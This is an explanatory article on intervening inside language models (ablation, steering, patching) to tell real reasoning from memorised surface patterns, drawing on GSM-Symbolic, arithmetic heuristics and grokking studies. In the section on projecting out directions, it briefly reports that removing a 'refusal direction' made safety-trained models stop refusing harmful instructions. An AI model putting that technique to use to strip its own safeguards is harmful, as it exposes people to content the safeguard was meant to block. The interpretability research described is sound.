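# Telling genuine capability from surface patterns by intervening inside language models

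## How a language model's internals are changed and measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is an early and much-studied example. *Selective Neuron Amplification* (Akhtar, 2026) illustrates a group of logic tasks with the prompt "If all philosophers are thinkers, and Socrates is a philosopher, then". On these tasks, a mid-sized GPT-2 gave the correct next token a probability between 0.35 and 0.47, which is high for a model with 50,257 tokens to choose from.

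The network could arrive at such a probability in at least two ways. It may combine the two premises, in which case it should do about as well with invented names and unfamiliar nouns. Or it may copy the ending of a form of argument that appears many times in its training text, often with Socrates in it. The probability alone doesn't show which process produced it. Akhtar suspects copying, because GPT-2 often answers such prompts confidently despite having no training in formal logic.

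Anyone with a copy of a language model can read every number it computes on the way to an answer, overwrite some of them partway through, let the computation finish and see whether the answer changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, work largely this way. Whether they can distinguish inference from copying this way depends a good deal on which parts they change, so this section describes the parts first.

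### From text to probabilities

GPT-2 and most of its successors are transformers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. The model looks up a vector for each token (a list of 1,024 numbers in the mid-sized GPT-2) and adds information about the token's position. This is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer of the model adds its output. The mid-sized GPT-2 has 24 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then

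x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. A block can only add to the stream, although it can add the negative of something already there and so cancel it.

The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, applies a fixed linear transformation and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, so if GPT-2 does combine "thinkers" with "Socrates" in the example, it has to use them to do so.

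The feed-forward block treats each position separately. It contains neurons, 4,096 per layer in the mid-sized GPT-2, and every neuron has two learned vectors, one for reading and one for writing. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the neuron's activation n comes from multiplying the stream by the reading vector and applying a nonlinear function. The block then adds up the writing vectors w, each in proportion to its neuron's activation:

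feedforward(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

The reading and writing vectors are weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. An activation is a number or vector that the model computes while processing a particular input and discards after the run.

Simplified formulas like these leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each block and again before the final readout. Because of this rescaling, the effect of adding a given vector depends somewhat on how large the stream already is.

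At the last position the model multiplies the final state of the stream by one more table of weights and obtains a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too, and (normalisation aside) a researcher can read off how much each head or neuron contributed to it directly. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

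Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, and some change inside the model adds 1 to only the first logit.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 3 | 0.844 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.114 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.042 |

Raising token A's logit by 1 increases its probability from 0.665 to 0.844, a gain of 0.179. Raising the logit by 1 again increases the probability to 0.936, a gain only about half as large. The log-odds of a probability p, defined as ln(p/(1−p)), rise by the same amount each time, from 0.687 to 1.687 to 2.687. Under the softmax formula, p/(1−p) for token A is exp(z_A) divided by the sum of the other tokens' exponentials, where z_A is token A's logit. Its log-odds are therefore z_A minus a term that does not depend on z_A, so adding 1 to the logit adds exactly 1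 to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability. Two researchers can judge the size of the same intervention's effect quite differently if one measures it in probability and the other in log-odds. Many experiments use a related measure, the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one.

Confidence means the probability a model gives to a particular answer, which may or may not be the correct one. A model that puts 0.9 on a wrong word is highly confident in its top answer but gives the correct one at most 0.1. Akhtar's figures of 0.35 to 0.47 are probabilities of the correct answer.

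All of this produces a single token. To write more, software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before answering, and the model then computes its answer from an input that includes those steps. Many recent models write such steps unprompted because their developers trained them to. When an experiment measures only the next token after the Socrates prompt, the model writes no intermediate steps, so any inference has to happen within one pass through the layers.

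### Circuits and features

Few behaviours depend on a single head or neuron. A circuit is a small set of a model's internal components that together produce a particular behaviour. One well-known circuit needs only two heads. The first, in an early layer, adds information to each position about the token just before it. The second, called an induction head, is in a later layer. It uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr", the two heads make "Dursley" more likely to come next. Ferrando and colleagues describe one automated way to search for circuits, in which an algorithm removes connections between components one by one and keeps only those whose removal changes the output.

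Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because the same neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network with more properties to represent than neurons gives each property its own direction in the space of possible activations, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. A feature, in this sense, is a direction that represents some property. The idea is older than transformers. In early word-vector models, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding "France" gave a result close to "Paris", as if the subtraction had isolated a direction for "capital of".

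Researchers find many such directions at once by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give its usual form. It takes in an activation vector x, computes a much longer list of feature strengths a, and rebuilds x from them:

a = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = aW₂ + b₂

Here σ is a nonlinear function, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the autoencoder's weights. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each row of W₂ is a feature direction, and the matching entry of a gives its strength on the current input. According to Zhang and colleagues, the list a is typically 16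 to 128 times as long as x. The reconstruction is never perfect, so x equals x̂ plus some error that the features do not cover.

### Five ways to change a model

Four of the operations below act on activations during a run and leave the model unchanged once the run ends, but edits to the weights persist in later runs.

Scaling a neuron multiplies its activation by a chosen number:

n → αn

Scaling a neuron's activation n by α amplifies the neuron when α is above 1 and suppresses it when α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 removes the neuron's contribution, which researchers call ablation, though some ablate by substituting the neuron's average activation instead of zero. The same formula applies to the output of a head or the strength of a sparse-autoencoder feature. Since a neuron writes nw to the stream, scaling it adds (α − 1)nw, which is zero for any α if the neuron's activation is zero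 on that input. Scaling therefore tests whether the output depends on how strongly a component is already contributing.

Adding a direction, also known as steering, puts a chosen vector v into the residual stream:

x → x + αv

The steering vector is often a difference in means. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran models on questions that call for reasoning, such as the value of (5+2)*3, and on questions that call for recall, such as the capital of the United States. They averaged the residual stream at the last token for each group and subtracted one average from the other. Unlike scaling, adding this vector changes the internal state even if the model wasn't computing anything related to it. Researchers use steering to test whether moving the internal state towards that of one kind of input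 shifts the output in the same direction.

Projecting a direction out does the reverse job. With v̂ the vector v scaled to length 1,

x → x − (x·v̂)v̂

If x is (3, 4) and v̂ is (1, 0), removing the part of x along v̂ leaves (0, 4). Ferrando and colleagues report a case in which researchers removed a "refusal direction" from the output of every component, and models with safety training stopped refusing harmful instructions. Removing a direction tests whether the output depends on whatever the model represents along it.

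Activation patching replaces an activation h from one run with the corresponding activation h̃ from another:

h → h̃

The effect of an intervention is the change in some measure of the model's output, such as the logit of a particular token. Suppose a second prompt has "dancers" where the Socrates prompt has "thinkers". A researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns the Socrates prompt with one head's output replaced by that head's output from the second prompt. If probability moves from "thinker" to "dancer", that head's output carries the information about which noun was in the premise. Patching in this way tests whether a particular part of the model carries the information that differs between two inputs.

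An intervention can also repair a model's disrupted computation. In a 2022 experiment recounted by Zhang and colleagues, Meng and colleagues added noise to the token vectors for "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle", and then restored the original activations one place at a time. The probability recovered when they restored activations in feed-forward blocks at the tokens of the name, or in later attention blocks at the final token.

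Editing weights changes the stored parameters θ:

θ → θ + M ⊙ Δθ

Δθ is the proposed change, and M is a mask that limits it to selected weights (⊙ means multiplication entry by entry). In the simplest case, M contains only zeros and ones. Researchers commonly choose Δθ by further training that rewards the wanted behaviour and penalises changes elsewhere. Patching activations cannot by itself settle whether particular weights hold what a behaviour requires. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that an activation can be important to an answer even if the module that produced it does not implement the ability in its own parameters. The module may only combine the results of earlier computation.

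### Why an intervention gives causal evidence

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that is strong whenever the model completes a syllogism correctly and weak when it fails. The direction might cause the correct answers, or something else might cause both, and the correlation fits either explanation equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Hidden common causes are likely in these models because an activation in a middle layer depends on everything in the layers before it. For example, familiar wording in the prompt could strengthen the direction and, by a separate route through the network, raise the logit of the right word.

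Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about that property, but not that the model uses it.

An intervention can distinguish the two explanations. The researcher keeps the prompt and all earlier computation unchanged, sets the strength of the direction by hand, and lets the model compute the rest. If the direction drives the answer, the answer should change. If familiar wording was driving both the direction and the answer by separate routes, the answer should stay the same, because the wording still affects it by the other route. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) requires that the researcher change only the internal quantity and that the output change the way the claim predicts.

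Whether such evidence is enough depends on the claim. Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. The lowest rung covers associations (does A go with B?), the middle rung covers interventions (does changing A change B?), and the top rung covers single cases (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the next. If changing an activation changes how often a model refuses requests, that is evidence that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the activation is the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect would carry over to new kinds of prompt. Experiments on language models mostly report averages over a set of prompts, which belong on the middle rung. The question of how GPT-2 reached its answer about Socrates belongs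 on the top rung, because it is about one answer to one prompt.

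## What separates a genuine capability from a surface pattern

Arguments about whether a model "really" has an ability often conflate three distinctions: whether the answer is stored or computed, whether the ability is narrow or general, and whether it is latent or absent. For example, if GPT-2 copies the ending of the Socrates syllogism from its training text, it has stored the answer, and it will probably fail when the wording is unfamiliar. These are separate claims, because a model can store an answer and still give it under any wording, or compute an answer by a rule that fails when the wording changes.

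A model has stored an answer if its weights link the question to the answer more or less directly, as they must for the capital of the United States. A model computes an answer if it derives the answer from parts of the input, as it must for most long sums. Stored and computed answers seem to depend on training data in different ways. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranked 5 million training documents by how much each influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. Individual documents influenced the factual answers much more strongly than the written reasoning. A document that influenced the reasoning on one maths problem also tended to influence the reasoning on other problems of the same type, which suggests that the models had learned a procedure from it and not just a result.

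A process is narrow or general depending on the range of inputs on which it gives right answers. A surface pattern is a learned regularity that is narrow because it gives right answers on familiar inputs but fails when irrelevant details change. A model can compute its answers and still rely on a surface pattern. For example, a model that multiplies whenever a question contains the word "discount" will be right on most shopping problems.

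A latent capability is one that the weights already support but that doesn't show in ordinary use. Wrong answers alone aren't enough to tell a latent capability from an absent one. Hong and colleagues raised four models' accuracy on reasoning questions by adding a reasoning direction while the models ran, without retraining them. Most of what produced the extra right answers must therefore already have been in the weights.

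### Three definitions of memorisation

Researchers who say that a model has memorised something may mean any of three things, and each comes with its own test.

Under the verbatim definition, a model has memorised a passage if it can repeat it word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the usual test, in which researchers give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest exactly. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the subject, reports that by a similar test the open model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Anyone with the training data can easily apply this definition, but it misses a lot. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocks every exact copy of training text, but the model still leaked that text when they asked for it in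 a slightly different style.

Word-for-word repetition is also weak evidence about the mechanism that produced it. Some passages are so formulaic that a model can rebuild them from the general pattern. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) separates this from reciting text that appeared many times in training. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that producing memorised strings is partly ordinary text generation. A researcher looking for a dedicated recitation circuit may therefore not find one.

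The counterfactual definition asks whether the answer would change if a training example had been missing. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced the measure for language models. Researchers train many models on different subsets of the data and compare those that saw an example x with those that did not:

mem(x) = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

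The original experiments used 400 models. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the examples with high scores were mostly unusual text, such as text in capitals, tables and passages that mixed languages. Ordinary sentences scored low because the models could learn to predict them from the rest of the data.

On the perturbational definition, a model has memorised a kind of problem if it solves familiar versions but its accuracy falls when irrelevant details change. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) turns this into a score for Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth:

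score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles the model still solves after a small change)

A model that solves 90% of the puzzles but fails a third of those after the change scores 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The score includes accuracy because a model that guesses at random is also inconsistent, even though it hasn't memorised anything.

The definitions classify even the phrase "Good morning" differently. Models reproduce it easily and it occurs in their training data, so a test of verbatim recall counts it as memorised. But removing any single document from that data would barely affect how well a model predicts the phrase, so its counterfactual score is close to zero. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase to argue against measures based on recall alone, since a model that has learned the language can predict it from context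 such as the time of day. The perturbational test gives the same result as the counterfactual one if the model switches to "Good evening" when the scene moves to nightfall.

The tests disagree in the opposite way on the rule about discounts. A model could learn the rule from thousands of shopping problems without being able to recite any of them, and removing one problem would change nothing. Only the perturbational test would detect it. This matters for surface patterns because the counterfactual measure filters out regularities that a model learns from many examples.

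### Changing the details of school maths problems

The best-known perturbation test starts from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school-level word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. The questions have been public since 2021, so they or their answers may have ended up in models' training data, a problem called contamination. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates by marking the names and numbers as variables, giving each variable a range of values and adding conditions, such as that a division must come out whole. They generated 50 questions from each template and gave all 5,000 to 25 models, which wrote out their steps before answering.

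In a harder version, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but has no bearing on the answer. In one problem Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The researchers also saw models treat "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. These are some of their 2024 results, as percentages of correct answers:

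| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were replicating steps from their training data rather than reasoning. The two right-hand columns support this explanation to very different degrees.

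The drops in the middle column are small, and the baseline is a score on only 100 questions. For a model that gets 85% right, such a score has a standard error of about √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 3.6 percentage points, if one treats the questions as independent. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by 4.3. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and fitted a model that allows each template its own difficulty:

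log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + u(template)

Here "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a generated one, u is the template's difficulty, and β₁ is the effect of changing the details. The effect was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the baseline score as exact, and they concede in an appendix that their results lose significance under a test that doesn't.

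The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, so that one containing 44 and 58 scores 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.40. Once they controlled for this quantity, the effect was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight remaining models. Microsoft's small model phi-2 stopped showing the effect when it wrote its solution as Python code and the computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that the effect came from weak arithmetic rather than a failure to understand the problem. The only models for which they found no explanation except learned patterns were gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B. They note that confirming any of these diagnoses would require methods such as activation patching.

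They did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which lower accuracy by far more than sampling error could explain. Showing the models eight worked examples of the same problem without the distracting clause did not restore their accuracy. School problems rarely contain a number that the answer doesn't need, so the models may have learned to use every number they are given. That would be reasonable in an exam, but it is still a surface pattern by the perturbational definition.

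These scores are now mostly of historical interest, although small open models still lose accuracy. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.9% on GSM-Symbolic before extra training and 79.6% after the best training method, and every model in the comparison scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Stronger models are largely unaffected by this kind of change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven families of changes at increasing strength to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when given distracting context, and most changes of format and wording had little effect on the stronger models.

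Harder problems and stranger changes still expose differences. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, and some open models dropped to zero on distorted text. Nearly all the models coped well when only the meaning-bearing words were replaced, so much of the loss seems to come from difficulty reading unusual formats. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also lists cases in which frontier models fail on altered olympiad-style problems, but these examples don't show how common such failures are.

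Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines, had been open for more than fifty years. No training document contained the proof, so the model can't have stored it. The same model presumably retrieves the capital of France from memory. Since one model can produce both kinds of answer within a single conversation, researchers have to determine for each answer whether it came from a real ability or a surface pattern.

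### A stored fact that works in any wording

"Paris" as the capital of France is one of the clearest examples of a stored answer, because a model can't derive it from the question. Yet a competent model also gives that answer to "What is France's seat of government?", to the same question in Korean, and to a riddle about the city where the French president works.

The verbatim test measures the wrong thing here. A model may well be able to recite a sentence that states the fact, but *FictionalQA* points out that models often learn facts without memorising any document that contains them. The result of the counterfactual test depends on how much text is removed. Removing one web page would make no difference, but removing every text that links Paris to the French government probably would. The perturbational test classes the fact as robust, because the answer stays the same when the question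 is reworded and changes to "Rome" when the question is about Italy.

A stored answer isn't necessarily a surface pattern. Recall is also an ability, and it is the right one for this question. Recall becomes a problem when someone treats the answer as evidence of a different ability, for instance when a researcher credits a model with solving a test problem whose answer it had stored.

The Paris case also shows a weakness in tests that change only irrelevant details. Suppose a model has stored "190" as the answer to the kiwi problem and recognises the problem by its meaning. It will still answer correctly if Oliver becomes Maria and the kiwis become plums, but it will fail if Friday's 44 becomes 46, because the right answer is then 196. A useful test therefore needs some changes that should leave the answer the same and some that should alter it in a known way.

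### Addition by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four open language models do arithmetic neither by recalling stored results nor by carrying out a procedure such as column addition. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and identified the components that matter by patching in activations from unrelated prompts such as "21 + 17 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in the second half of the model then raise the logit of the right answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

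Most of these neurons follow rules that a person can recognise. One fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain interval, or when the result has a particular remainder. No single rule gives the answer, but the neurons' contributions add up. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron adds 1 to the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another does the same for numbers from 140 to 160, and a third for numbers ending in 8. The logit of 158 then rises by 3, while those of other numbers, such as 148 and 155, rise by at most 2.

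To check that the model depends on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues ablated the neurons for one type of rule and compared accuracy on prompts where the rule applies and prompts where it does not. Accuracy on the relevant prompts fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on the others. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero. Ablating the neurons for several rules that applied to a given prompt lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from throughout its training, ablating 25 neurons per layer for rules that applied brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the researchers examined.

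They describe the result as a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation. The model got sums wrong because the applicable rules added less to the right number's logit, even though slightly more rules applied on average than in the sums it got right.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku combines partial results in a comparable way. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95. The last digit comes from a stored lookup table, but the model also applies this table to inputs that don't look like sums. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same feature for 6 + 9 helps to predict the year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. Replacing this feature with the one for 9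 + 9 changes the predicted year to 1998.

Researchers disagree about whether partial rules fully explain how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that encodes both size and remainders, and proposed that the models add by rotating it. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as one of several components. Neither account resembles column addition, although transformers can learn a complete procedure. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer, trained only on addition, whose whole method its developers were able to verify.

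Partial rules make it hard to separate stored answers from computed ones. Training stored each rule, but the model computes the answer from their sum, and it can do so for pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data. Removing low-curvature weights, which matter most for reciting memorised text, also impairs arithmetic. Here the perturbational test measures a degree of generality. If 226 becomes 227, the right answer changes, and the model usually gives the new one, though less reliably than a calculator would.

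### Two solutions inside one small network

Nobody knows the full mechanism in the cases so far, so it is hard to check whether a test's result is correct. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a case simple enough to work out almost completely. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

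The network soon got every training pair right but failed on most unseen pairs. About 10,000 passes through the data later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. The network answered the training pairs perfectly at both stages, but by the second it was producing those answers in a different way.

The final network treats numbers as positions on a circle. It first converts the inputs a and b into sines and cosines at a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. Each input is then an angle, wa or wb. The attention and feed-forward blocks combine them by the standard identities

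cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

which amounts to adding the angles. A full turn brings the angle back to where it started, so the subtraction of 113 takes care of itself. For every candidate answer c, the output weights then compute

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This is 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer. The network sums the results over its frequencies to get c's logit.

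The sum matters because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. The main network in the study used the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At the other four frequencies, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five frequencies are weighted equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

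Nanda and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by ablation. They measured the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer, so lower is better. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they projected out the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

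They then applied two of these ablations to copies of the network saved throughout training. For the restricted loss, they broke the logits down into frequencies, kept only a constant and the terms for a + b at the five key frequencies, and measured the loss. A low restricted loss means the circular method is good enough by itself. For the excluded loss, they deleted only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. A memorised table of answers should be spread over all frequencies, so deleting five of them should hardly damage it. If the excluded loss is high, the network depends on the circular method even for pairs it has seen.

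Up to about pass 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the network moved from the memorised solution to a general one, but the ordinary losses on both training and unseen pairs stayed flat. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution.

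In the middle period, the three contrasts diverge. A researcher who looked only at the training pairs would see perfect answers and could not tell that the network was changing how it produced them. A researcher who tested unseen pairs would conclude that the network couldn't add, although a general method was already forming in its weights. That method was at least partly a latent capability, and ablation could detect it before any behavioural test could.

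It helped that the researchers already knew which five frequencies to look for in the network's earlier stages. They had taken these from the finished network, so they could not have computed the measures before training ended. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other training settings can lead networks to different methods for the same task. An ablation designed for one method could therefore wrongly suggest that a network using another has no method at all. Later work has strengthened the theory behind the Fourier account. For example, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives how such features emerge in an even simpler network. Nobody has anything close to such a complete description of a large language model answering an ordinary question.

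### Which definition to use

The perturbational definition is the best one for judging evidence from interventions. It requires only the model and a way of varying the question. Researchers who intervene on a language model usually start from a finished model, often without access to its training data. They can't apply the verbatim definition without that data, and they can't apply the counterfactual definition without training many more models. Both of those definitions also relate an answer to particular texts, but a surface pattern need not come from any particular text. The perturbational definition also matches the concern behind the debate, which is that a model that answers one question correctly may fail on a slightly different one.

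Some of the changes to a problem should alter the right answer, because otherwise a model could pass by repeating a stored answer. The changes should also not make the problem harder by accident, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic did. Accuracy over many variants describes a model's general behaviour, so a claim about one answer also needs evidence that the same components produced that answer and the answers to its variants.

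A researcher testing the Socrates prompt should therefore try invented names and nouns, and also change the second premise to "Socrates is a thinker", from which it does not follow that he is a philosopher. GPT-2 is drawing an inference if the heads and neurons that raise the right word's logit in the original prompt also do so with the invented words and stop when the conclusion no longer follows, but it is copying if they do so only when the text mentions Socrates.

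## What a confident output does and does not show

A high probability does not show that a model worked an answer out, because several different processes can make a model equally confident. Researchers therefore cannot use it in place of tracing which components produce the answer and its variants, even though tracing takes a lot of work. The word "confidence" is also ambiguous, because researchers use it for at least three quantities.

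### Three quantities called confidence

The probability a model gives its top answer equals the probability it gives the correct answer only when the model is right. Suppose a model gives the four options of a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and the second option is correct. If an intervention changes the first two probabilities to 0.50 and 0.35, the model becomes less confident in its top answer and more confident in the correct one.

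A model's confidence depends on the overall scale of its logits. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant before the softmax. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 0.665, but dividing the logits by 0.5 raises this to 0.867. The ranking of the tokens and the computation inside the model stay the same.

The third quantity is an internal signal, a pattern in the activations that varies with how sure the model is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with the option of declining to answer. The probability a model gave its chosen option in the first round, whether or not that option was correct, predicted whether it would decline in the second. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers built a steering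 vector by contrasting 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases. The model had answered correctly in all 50, so the vector could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector made the model decline less often, and subtracting it made the model decline more often.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in words. Stated confidence was worse than output probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it improved predictions of when a model would decline to answer. They concluded that both measures capture only part of the internal signal.

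### Why a high probability does not identify the mechanism

Training raises the probability of whatever continuation the data or the reward favours. When a model learns to predict text, its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's logit is p − 1, so training pushes the logit up with a strength of 1 − p. The push is 0.8 when p is 0.2 and 0.05 when p is 0.95. This strength depends only on p, not on how the model arrived at it. Similarly, when reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached them.

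Training favours some mechanisms over others. In Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, for example, weight decay removed the memorised solution, but one could not detect that change from the network's confidence on its training pairs.

Recall, copying, a heuristic and a real computation can all raise the probability of the correct token. For example, a model can recall "Paris", copy "Dursley" from earlier in the prompt, multiply because a question contains the word "discount", or add two angles to find a sum modulo 113. Contamination can also raise the probability of a test answer without giving the model any new ability.

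A high output probability does not show which mechanism produced it. A logit is a sum, so it is the same whether recall adds 5 and computation adds 1, or recall adds 1 and computation adds 5.

Confidence can still be evidence of how a model reached its answer. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability above 0.9 on 60% of the questions it answers by recall and on 20% of those it answers with a heuristic. Seeing such a probability would then triple the odds of recall relative to the heuristic. But a researcher could only know those rates by identifying the mechanism behind many answers without relying on confidence.

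### Right answers that depend on different parts of the prompt

A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) use this example to criticise earlier experiments that treated every correct completion as recall. They re-examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, completes correctly. About 510 of the completions may have come from heuristics. In 335, the prompt's wording suggested the answer even without the subject, in 155 the person's name did, and in 20 both did. Only about 478 had a well-known subject and no sign of a heuristic.

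These counts show only that a heuristic was available, since a model may have learned where Lindgren was born even though her name also gives a clue. Adding noise to the subject's token vectors tests more directly whether an answer depends on the subject. Among correct completions, those that the wording alone suggested tended to lose a smaller share of their probability under noise (rank correlation −0.41), so correct answers depended on the subject to different degrees.

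Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts to compare exact recall, heuristics and guesswork more cleanly. For exact recall, they used well-known subjects and kept only correct answers with no sign of a heuristic. For heuristics, they used invented subjects, such as Hirashima Hideyoshi, whom GPT-2 XL identifies as a Japanese citizen. In these two sets, an answer had to be among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. For guesswork, they used obscure subjects and answers that appeared under only one wording.

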